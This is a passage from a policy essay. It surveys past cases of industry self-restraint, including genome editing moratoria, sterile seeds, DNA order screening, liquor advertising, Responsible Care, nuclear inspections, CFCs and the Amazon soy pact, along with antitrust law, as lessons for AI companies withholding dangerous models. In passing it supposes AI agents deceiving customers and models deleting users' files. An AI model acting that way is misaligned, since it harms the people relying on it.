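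Berg chose the participants, mainly from his own field. The committee that wrote the 1976 guidelines had just one nonscientist. It started without any specialist in epidemiology or infectious disease, though the dangers it had to assess largely involved infection. NIH, which ran the system, was also the main promoter of the research.

The organisers could argue that a conference on eugenics and biological warfare would not have agreed on anything in three and a half days. The Office of Technology Assessment also points out that the scientists accepted the burden of showing that their work was safe. But the narrow guest list caused problems even on the technical questions. Fredrickson later conceded that the rules would have been better if experts on infection had helped to write them. In 1978 the government gave outsiders many more seats on the committee.

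### Babies with edited genes

Human genetic engineering became a practical question again four decades later, when a cheap and fairly precise editing tool called CRISPR made heritable genome editing look possible. Heritable editing changes an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on to its own children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by Baltimore, declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create a child until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They did not object to laboratory research.

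At the next summit, in 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui claimed that twin girls, Lulu and Nana, had been born after he edited their genes to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Several scientists abroad had known about his plans and kept quiet. The world learned of the births largely because he wanted recognition for them. A clinic that sold edited embryos privately to rich parents would have no such motive, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell that a healthy-looking child had edited genes. Scientists' habit of publishing their work, which probably protected the 1974 pause, would not help much in detecting such a clinic.

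In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called on governments to forbid the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow particular uses if it gave notice, consulted others and had broad support at home. The proposal was more demanding than the 2015 statement because governments, unlike a summit, can punish people.

In May 2025, three organizations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on editing the human germline (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). Their call has no legal force, but they hope it will guide legislators, according to BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*.

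Most of the companies represented by the trade groups that support a moratorium on heritable gene editing would lose little from it. They sell or develop treatments for existing patients that don't affect the patients' descendants, and another scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their products. This self-interest makes their support for a moratorium more dependable.

A ten-year moratorium would be ruinous for a company that wants to edit embryos. Two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced in 2025 that they would do research towards embryo editing. In November the three bodies restated their position because of such commercial efforts, and rejected the argument that the technology was ready (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

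*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives three reasons to wait: there is little medical need, the technique has not been proven safe, and nobody has resolved the ethical questions, such as whether it would lead to eugenics. One safety problem is mosaicism, in which an edit reaches some of an embryo's cells but not others. In June 2026, ISCT drew attention to a report that a newer editing method had repaired some mutations in human embryos but created others.

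The point about medical need is strong, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. It's less convincing for the few couples who can't produce an unaffected embryo. Under a moratorium, they could lose the chance of a healthy child who is genetically their own. But a mistake would harm a person who never agreed to the experiment and who could pass the mistake on to their children. Waiting seems right while researchers are still finding unintended changes in edited embryos.

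*Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) reports that the technique is banned in the United States, across Europe and in much of the rest of the world. The American ban depends on a clause in spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials, and Congress has to keep renewing it. A start-up could also move to a country without a ban. The moratorium therefore has more legal support than the 1974 pause did, but it has to restrain far more people for much longer, and one of them has already defied it.

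### Seeds that won't grow

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta & Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make crops produce sterile seeds. Farmers could sell the harvest but couldn't replant it, so they would have to buy new seed every year. Opponents called the technology "Terminator". Monsanto, one of the world's largest seed companies, agreed to buy Delta & Pine Land that spring and became the opponents' main target. Critics were especially worried about poor farmers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of whom replant seed saved from their harvests.

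In April 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell any sterile-seed technology until independent experts had reviewed it. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, then urged the company's board to give up on sterile seeds. On October 4 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, publicly committed in a letter to Conway not to commercialise them.

Monsanto gave up very little at the time by making this promise. In *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President*, Shapiro (1999) acknowledged that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology. The version it expected to acquire was at least five years from sale and might never work well enough. He also refused to rule out a related method that would leave the seeds fertile but switch off the engineered trait, so farmers who replanted them would get a crop without, say, the insect resistance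 they had originally paid for. Campaigners were not satisfied, because this method could protect much of the same income. The ETC Group complained in *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) that Monsanto was still working on other "Traitor Technologies".

AstraZeneca, which also had a seed business, made a similar pledge in 1999. In 2000 the members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field trials of such seeds until adequate scientific evidence justified them, and that they hold back commercial approval as well. They reaffirmed this in 2006. The recommendation isn't binding and the United States has never joined the convention, but India and Brazil passed their own bans.

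No company is known to have sold sterile seeds of this kind since, but the industry kept some interest in them. In 2003 the International Seed Federation published a paper in favour of the technology, co-written by a Monsanto employee, according to GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*, a campaigners' account. Monsanto abandoned its purchase of Delta & Pine Land at the end of 1999 but bought the company in 2007. It then owned a share in the patent but still did not sell sterile seeds.

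Conscience may have played some part in Monsanto's decision. Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, attributes the change of plan above all to Conway's rebuke, but also notes that the technology had uncertain commercial potential, that Monsanto's share price was suffering, and that the controversy might have scared off companies interested in a deal with Monsanto. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reported that some experts thought Monsanto feared American farmers would give up genetically modified seed altogether.

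The timing also suggests that public anger mattered more than conscience. The effect on farmers who save seed was obvious from the start, since the invention's purpose was to prevent replanting, yet Monsanto promised to give it up only after about 18 months of protest. But anger alone probably can't explain why companies have avoided the technology for more than 25 years. They had other ways to get the same result. Hybrid crops don't breed true, so farmers already buy new hybrid seed each year, and seed companies use patents and contracts to forbid replanting of other crops. In 2013, the US Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto in a dispute over replanted soybeans.

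A company that sold sterile seeds would also have gained little, because farmers would have noticed at once and could have bought fertile ones from a competitor. Each company therefore had good reason not to sell them whatever the others did, so this was not much of a prisoner's dilemma. The case shows that an industry can leave a technology unused for decades, but it is poor evidence that companies will give up something they badly want to sell.

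### Checking orders for DNA

Scientists often buy DNA from companies that manufacture it to order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a short piece of smallpox DNA, which drew attention to how little some suppliers checked. In 2009 five companies set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and all agreed to compare each order with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check who the customer was. This is a restricted release, since the companies still sell sensitive DNA to legitimate laboratories.

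The founders were Blue Heron, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies. Together they made 80% of all synthesised genes, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. They invited other suppliers to join, and by 2022 the consortium had 23 members. The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* still puts the consortium's share at roughly 80%, so the new members seem to have only maintained that share as the industry grew.

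A high market share gives less protection than one might expect, because a person who wants something dangerous doesn't choose a supplier at random and give up if refused. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen their orders perfectly and two don't screen at all. Someone who tries three suppliers without knowing which is which has a chance of

1 − (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8) = 53%

of reaching at least one that doesn't screen. Someone who knows which two they are will simply go to one of them. The consortium still makes misuse harder, and it may catch people who are careless or poorly informed.

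Members must pay for screening software and trained staff, and they may lose honest customers when a check delays an order. The cost matters more as DNA gets cheaper. If reviewing a suspicious-looking order takes $50 of staff time, that is 5% of a $1,000 sale but half of a $100 sale. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge less. But screening also lowers members' risk of being blamed for a disaster, and some customers may prefer a responsible supplier.

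Breaches are hard to see from outside. To join the consortium, a company has to demonstrate that it can screen, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody requires it to pass another test later. A member could let its standards slip for years without its competitors finding out. Outside tests have found gaps in the industry's screening. Regular unannounced tests would be a fairly easy improvement, because an inspector can pose as an ordinary customer and doesn't need to see a company's secrets.

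The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 that closely resembles the consortium's procedure. In 2024 the White House adopted a framework that would require scientists with federal grants to buy from suppliers that screen orders. NIH had used grant conditions in much the same way in 1976. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Later that year the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty.

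AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform standards would support innovation and prevent regulatory capture. Firms that already screen DNA orders have an interest in a law that sets these standards, because it would impose the same costs on competitors who undercut them. The public would benefit too, because a law could cover suppliers that don't screen and that a voluntary agreement can't reach. A national law wouldn't cover all of them, because customers can order DNA from abroad.

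## Joint restraint in chemicals, nuclear power, liquor advertising and soy

American distillers kept their advertising off the radio for 60 years, although no law required them to. For almost 20 years, the companies that bought most of the soy grown in the Brazilian Amazon refused any that came from newly cleared forest. Both agreements lasted far longer than the pause on recombinant DNA, and both ended when the companies decided that keeping them cost too much.

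Most agreements of this kind restrict how a company behaves but let it keep selling its product. A distiller that stayed off the radio could still sell all the whiskey people would buy. Such an agreement is easier to keep than a promise to withhold an AI model, which could cost a company all the revenue from that model. The abandonment of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is closer to withholding a model, because chemical companies were selling CFCs at a profit when scientists discovered that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer.

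### Liquor on the air

When Prohibition ended in 1933, American distillers got their licences back but feared losing them again. They agreed in 1936 not to advertise on radio and extended the ban to television in 1948. No document explains why, but in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*, a spokeswoman for their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, called the radio ban a peace offering.

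The distillers' ban on broadcast advertising was easy to police because anybody with a radio could hear a breach. It may also have saved them money. Suppose two distillers each earn 10 points a year under the ban. A broadcast campaign costs 2 points and, if only one of them runs it, takes 3 points of sales from the other. The advertiser then earns 11 and its rival 7. If both advertise, the campaigns cancel out and each earns 8, which is 2 less than under the ban.

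This no longer holds if the distillers are losing customers to companies outside the ban. Beer and wine companies had never joined it, and distillers resented those companies' freedom to advertise, according to Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads*. Brewers spent $626 million on television advertising in 1995, while distillers spent $227.6 million on advertising of every kind, according to figures the council gave to the Los Angeles Times (1997). Sales of spirits had been falling for 15 years. If broadcasting also wins each distiller 3 points of sales from beer, both earn 11 when both advertise, so the ban makes them worse off.

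Seagram broke the ban in March 1996 with a commercial for its Crown Royal whiskey, shown on a cable channel during an equestrian event. In June it ran the commercial on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. The company complained that the ban penalised spirits, since beer and wine faced no such ban, as Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996) reported. Domecq had already broken the ban by advertising brandy on Spanish-language television over the years, according to Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Those commercials caused much less controversy, and the other distillers did not follow.

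On November 7, five months after the Texas broadcast, the council dropped the ban for everyone, the Minnesota Daily reported. A May 1996 Supreme Court decision helped persuade it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The court ruled that Rhode Island could not ban advertisements of liquor prices, which made it less likely that Congress could lawfully punish the distillers with its own advertising ban. Seagram's first commercial ran two months before the ruling, so the ruling can't explain it, but it lowered the risk for companies that were still hesitating.

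The big television networks held out longer. President Bill Clinton asked broadcasters to keep refusing liquor commercials. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses stations, considered an inquiry, but only two of its four sitting members supported one, short of the three votes needed. Distillers meanwhile advertised on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes. NBC became the first network to accept their commercials in December 2001, but dropped the plan the following March under pressure from Congress. The networks had plenty of other advertisers and their stations needed government licences, so refusing liquor commercials cost them less than it cost the distillers. An industry's restraint can therefore partly outlast its agreement if the businesses it depends on refuse to help it advertise or sell.

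### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Jennifer Nash observed in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

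Responsible Care lists more than 100 management practices but sets no limits on pollution. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company choose its own target, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year, and one of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing.

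King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those firms were members at a time. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the typical amount for its size and branch of the industry.

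They found that members cut their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. It is safest to conclude that members did not improve faster than non-members; it is less certain that they improved more slowly.

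The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over those years, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction that the programme did not cause. After 1990, non-members reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

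Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to be members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this problem as adverse selection. A dirty company gains most from a respectable label, and if nobody checks, it can get the label without paying to clean up. King and Lenox themselves raise a more innocent possibility, that members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier than they were.

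Economists who later matched members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members, using records up to 2001, also found no benefit for pollution. Members' plants emitted about 16% more, weighted by toxicity. But in the same kind of comparison, the programme cut accidents by roughly two thirds. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, so managers who learn how to prevent one have a strong reason to do so, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If AI companies behave similarly, they will readily share methods for stopping a model from deleting a customer's files, but will be much less willing to give up something profitable that endangers strangers.

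An official of the chemical association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded to the criticism in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The official said the association had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with outside verification. The association then required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. King believes his research with Lenox helped bring about the improvement. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, he argues that successful programmes have impartial checks and face pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

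Certification makes it harder for a member to do nothing. But a company can have a proper system for managing its waste without producing less of it, so a certified company can pollute more than an uncertified one. An AI company could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures and still release a dangerous model, unless the agreement also stated what a model must not be able to do.

### Inspecting one another's reactors

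The American nuclear industry built a stricter system. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), referring to the risk the utilities shared. Another bad accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them, including the best-run ones.

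The institute sends teams of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other utilities to each plant, where they watch people work and give the plant a grade. Chief executives learn the grades at a private meeting, in front of their peers. A poor grade also costs money, because the utilities' jointly owned insurer considers grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, backs up this system with its power to close a plant.

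Embarrassment was not always enough. The institute criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, and its two most senior executives soon left. King and Lenox also count two occasions on which the institute shared its own findings with the commission, one of which ended with the commission ordering a shutdown.

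Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. In 1980 a typical American reactor shut itself down about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. By the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement wasn't due to the institute alone.

King and Lenox list some reasons why the institute did better than Responsible Care. The institute had fewer companies to watch, and government regulation limited competition between them. Most utilities at the time had a local monopoly, so one that spent heavily on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less. The institute also had the commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". There are few frontier AI companies, but they compete fiercely, and American law does not yet give any agency the power to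 close one down. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, combined with an agency that can block a release, would come fairly close to the nuclear arrangement.

The nuclear institute also had an easier job because it has only ever asked utilities to run their reactors well, never to turn one off for good. A reactor that keeps shutting down unexpectedly earns less, so much of the institute's advice was profitable to follow. The institute also keeps its reports on individual plants secret, which encourages staff to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to judge whether its grades are fair.

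### CFCs

CFCs don't burn and are hardly poisonous, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and break down ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

In June 1975 S.C. Johnson, which makes polishes and insect sprays, became the first company to announce that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. It acted alone, but the sacrifice was small because hydrocarbon gases cost less and could do the same job in many products. Other aerosol makers were annoyed, but customers were already turning to pumps and roll-ons, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs from most spray cans.

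Those steps removed a large part of American consumption. But most other countries kept using CFCs in aerosols, and industry everywhere found more uses for them in cooling, insulation and cleaning electronic parts. By the mid-1980s the world was making about as much of the two main CFCs as it had in 1974. The early withdrawals had delayed growth in production by roughly a decade, and without them production would presumably have climbed much higher.

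In newspaper advertisements in 1975, DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting the ozone layer. The promise did not depend on what its competitors did. But DuPont never defined reputable evidence or named anyone else to judge it, so it was free to go on selling while the research continued. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival similarly left OpenAI to decide which rivals qualified.

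DuPont looked for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s, then cut the work back around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. The substitutes cost considerably more than CFCs, and no refrigerator maker would pay extra while its competitors could buy the cheaper chemicals. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont supported international limits and said it could supply substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. American producers particularly disliked the prospect of a law that restricted them but not European companies.

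In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members also agreed to stop trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a company could not move its factory to one of those countries and sell back to members, and a country that refused to join lost customers. Later amendments banned CFCs completely, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest, and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

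Three senators reminded DuPont's chairman of the 1975 promise, and in early March 1988 he replied that the science did not yet justify stopping production. Within two weeks a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. It kept its promise thirteen years after making it, and six months after governments had agreed to force everyone to cut back. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company was well placed to sell the more expensive replacements. A company whose main product was under threat might have disputed the evidence for longer.

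Substitutes made the ban on CFCs tolerable because people who wanted cold food did not care which gas kept it cold. An AI company can sometimes offer a substitute too, as OpenAI did when it replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with another model seven weeks after the planned launch was shelved. This does not work when customers are paying for the dangerous ability itself, such as a model's skill at finding security flaws. A substitute can also cause new problems. The gases that replaced CFCs turned out to contribute powerfully to global warming, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

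Scientists can also check compliance from a distance, because CFCs collect in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again. Air monitoring could not detect a secret training run in this way.

### Soy from cleared forest

In 2006 Greenpeace published a report accusing supermarkets, fast-food companies and agribusiness of a "forest crime" for buying soy grown on recently cleared Amazon land, according to Mongabay's *Amazon Soy Moratorium* (2017). The main traders agreed that year to stop buying soy from newly cleared land there. They eventually set the cut-off date at July 2008, so farmers could still sell soy from fields cleared before then. The Brazilian government later endorsed the agreement, which became known as the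 Amazon Soy Moratorium.

Monitoring of the soy moratorium relied mainly on satellites. Analysts looked for clearings of more than 25 hectares in every municipality that grew a significant amount of soy, and checked whether anyone had planted soy on the cleared land. Rausch, in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium*, reports that this monitoring covered 98% of the soy area in the 2018–19 season. Traders had to stop buying from any farm that broke the moratorium, and independent auditors reviewed their lists of suppliers each year, as NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land* explains.

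The signatories bought about 90% of the soy sold in the region, according to the Good News Network. That is a slightly higher share than the DNA suppliers' consortium has, and it probably mattered more because soy is bulky. A farmer with thousands of tonnes to sell needs a buyer with trucks, silos and space at a port, and the companies outside the pact had limited capacity.

#### How much forest it saved

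Forest clearing accounted for 30% of the growth in the Amazon's soy area before the agreement and about 1% afterwards, according to research led by Holly Gibbs of the University of Wisconsin, described in Mongabay's *Brazil’s soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). The agreement may not explain the whole drop, because the government was also cracking down on illegal clearing in the same years.

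Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the pact's effect from that of a general crackdown on clearing in the Amazon. They measured how deforestation changed after 2006 on land suitable for soy compared with land that wasn't. They then compared that difference with the same difference in the neighbouring savanna, where the pact did not apply. A general crackdown should have affected both kinds of land in the Amazon, so this method largely removes its effect. They estimate that the pact prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, give or take 9,000. They add that it could not have worked so well without the government's satellite monitoring and register of farms.

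The pact was fairly easy for everyone to keep, because the region had plenty of old cattle pasture to plant with soy. According to NewsNation, the soy area in the Amazon grew by 344% between 2009 and 2022, while deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69%. The traders gave up one source of soy and had more than enough from others. An AI company that withholds its best model doesn't usually have another that its customers like as much.

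#### The competition case

Soy farmers objected that the pact was stricter than the law. Brazil's Forest Code lets a landowner in the Amazon clear 20% of the property, but the traders would not buy soy from land cleared after 2008, even when the clearing was legal. The farmers saw the traders, who bought nearly the whole crop, as jointly imposing a rule that no legislature had passed.

Members of the agriculture committee in Brazil's lower house complained to CADE, the national competition authority. In August 2025 its investigators opened a case against two trade associations and 30 exporters, on the theory that the pact was an illegal agreement between competitors. A company found guilty could have been fined up to 20% of its annual turnover. The investigators also ordered the group to stop its audits at once and to stop collecting or sharing commercial information about soy.

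The authority's governing council upheld that order on September 30 but postponed it until January 1, 2026, to give the two sides time to talk. According to CADE, the commissioner in charge of the case argued that swapping information about suppliers and volumes can weaken competition even if nobody mentions prices. Traders could trust one another because they shared lists of offending farms and let auditors check their purchases, and the authority wanted to end both practices. In November, Supreme Court justice Flávio Dino suspended every case about the pact nationwide until the full court could rule (STF, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025).

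Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) later tested the cartel theory in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* by comparing the prices farmers received in municipalities covered by the pact with prices elsewhere. They found no systematic difference, as Bouças (2026) explains in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*. That is good evidence that the traders were not using the pact to push prices down. It is weaker evidence on whether the pact hurt farmers who had legally cleared a field and could not sell the soy, because average prices would not reflect that loss. Some of the researchers work for Greenpeace and WWF, which campaigned for the pact.

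#### The tax laws

A tax law ended the pact. From January 1, 2026, Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-growing state, stopped giving tax incentives to companies that took part. According to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025), grain traders received about 4.7 billion reais from these incentives between 2019 and 2024, and ADM and Bunge received about 1.5 billion each. That is around 250 million reais a year for each company.

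A law like this is the reverse of a fine for releasing a dangerous product. In the game used earlier, two firms score 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if neither does. If the state takes *T* points from every firm that holds back, each scores 3 − *T* when both do. Once *T* is more than 2, both would rather have no agreement, however much they trust each other and however good the monitoring is.

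The traders' association, Abiove, told Mato Grosso at the start of January that it was leaving the pact. By January 5 the pact's website no longer listed Abiove or about two thirds of the companies, Reuters reported in *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). Each company was free to stay and forgo the incentives, but by July none remained listed, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026). Abiove said that each company would now be responsible for its own conservation promises, a return from joint to unilateral restraint.

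On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the pact had been constitutional all along. The court also ended the lawsuits and official proceedings against the pact, including CADE's, according to Folhapress' *STF extingue todos os processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça* (2026). But it let Mato Grosso and Rondônia keep denying tax incentives and free land to companies that join such agreements. Dino, whose opinion prevailed, reasoned that a private company may buy soy from whomever it likes and that a state need not reward it for doing so. Three justices would have left the pact's validity to CADE, as Macia (2026) reports in *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*. The court's president agreed that the pact was valid but thought the state laws were invalid because they use taxes to punish companies for protecting the environment.

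So the traders may lawfully revive the agreement, but they would lose money if they did. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) notes that Abiove welcomed the ruling but spoke of the pact in the past tense. Mato Grosso's soy growers promised to fight anything that resembled it.

Rausch and colleagues project that the pact's end will lead to another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation by 2035. The growers point out that deforestation has instead fallen so far. In the first half of 2026 it was the lowest for that period in a decade, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). Six months is too short to test the projection. Fires were unusually limited, total deforestation depends heavily on how strictly the government enforces its own laws, and a landowner who now sees a market for soy grown on newly cleared land may take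 several years to clear forest and plant the crop.

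## Whether competitors may lawfully agree not to release

American AI companies that agreed to hold back a dangerous model could be breaking the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890. Section 1 of the act forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply this only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw much ordinary business. For example, a baker who promises a café all of Monday's bread can't sell it to anyone else. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

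Some agreements are illegal per se, or in themselves. If competitors fix prices, divide up customers or agree to limit what they produce, a court normally condemns the agreement without asking why they made it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefit to competition. Which rule applies often decides the case, because a defendant in a per se case can't offer a justification. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se violations as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

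An agreement to withhold AI models looks like a limit on production. When oil producers agree to pump less, their customers pay more for less oil. When AI companies agree to sell weaker models than they could, their customers also get less than competition would have given them, even if the companies have a different motive.

The Supreme Court explained its hostility to such limits in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sports, had restricted how many football games colleges could show on television. The Court said it ordinarily condemns limits on output per se because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It nevertheless applied the rule of reason to the NCAA, because colleges can't play football unless they agree on things like the size of the field. The NCAA still lost because colleges could play without the television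 limits.

AI companies would find it hard to use the exception the Court made for the NCAA, because a company can build a chatbot without agreeing on anything with its rivals. Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that courts sometimes hesitate to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with. That may be the companies' better argument, since no American court has ruled on an AI pause.

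### When engineers pleaded safety

An agreement judged under the rule of reason may still be unlawful. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, shoddy work that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and the Court would not let an industry argue that its own market was an exception.

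On this view, the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition. An agreement that saved a million lives but did nothing for competition would have no benefit that a court could count. Felstead thinks a court might treat an agreement about AI more leniently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. That is a reasonable hope, but a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Supreme Court knew this when it rejected the engineers' safety argument in 1978.

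One of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposes a safety exception even if courts could make one. The expert argues that antitrust agencies have no expertise in weighing safety against competition, and that once they accept safety as an excuse, they will have to consider many other social goals too. This is persuasive about the limits of antitrust officials' expertise, but it doesn't help the public if no other official has the power to act.

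A company could instead argue that safety helps competition. Customers can't easily tell whether an AI agent will deceive them, so some may refuse to buy one. If rivals agree on a common test for deception, customers can compare products and may buy more of them. This argument could work well for shared tests, but it is much weaker for an agreement to sell nothing, because customers would have no new products to compare.

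### What two groups of carmakers did

Judges and officials have good reason to distrust rivals who agree on safety matters. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing devices that reduce air pollution. The companies had agreed to share their patents on these devices, so none could get ahead of the others by inventing a better one. According to the government, they also agreed not to install a device before a set date.

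The government alleged that the carmakers had told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices made by outside companies, so the law would require exhaust controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then found they could have their own ready in time. They settled the case in October 1969 without admitting guilt, promising not to make such agreements again and to license patents to others free of charge.

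German carmakers did something similar forty years later. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car with a bigger tank can use more of it between refills. From 2009 to 2014 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on the sizes of these tanks and on how far a car should go before a refill. The European Commission found that they knew how to clean the exhaust better than the law required but had avoided competing to do so. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel.

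In both cases the companies held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas an AI pause would hold back the dangerous technology itself. This difference is important, but a single agreement can do both. Suppose AI companies agree that every model must pass a certain safety test before release. The agreement sets only a minimum if each company remains free to exceed it. But if they also agree not to advertise or build anything safer, they have done what the carmakers did. A company that wants to comply with the law should insist that any common standard is only a minimum.

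The European Union punished the German carmakers under Article 101 of its founding treaty, which forbids agreements that limit "technical development". The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking this rule. But the same article allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. In 1999 the Commission approved a pact under this exception among nearly all the makers of washing machines sold in Europe, who agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. It counted the buyers' savings on electricity and estimated that the environmental benefit was more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. European law therefore seems more open than American law to a pact that removes a harmful product. But the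 washing-machine makers kept competing with better machines, and an AI pause that stopped everyone's best models would be harder to approve.

### Four ways to hold back

A company that decides alone to withhold a model breaks no rule against agreements, even if its rivals do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that the regional phone companies all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the customers had described similar behaviour but no facts that suggested an agreement.

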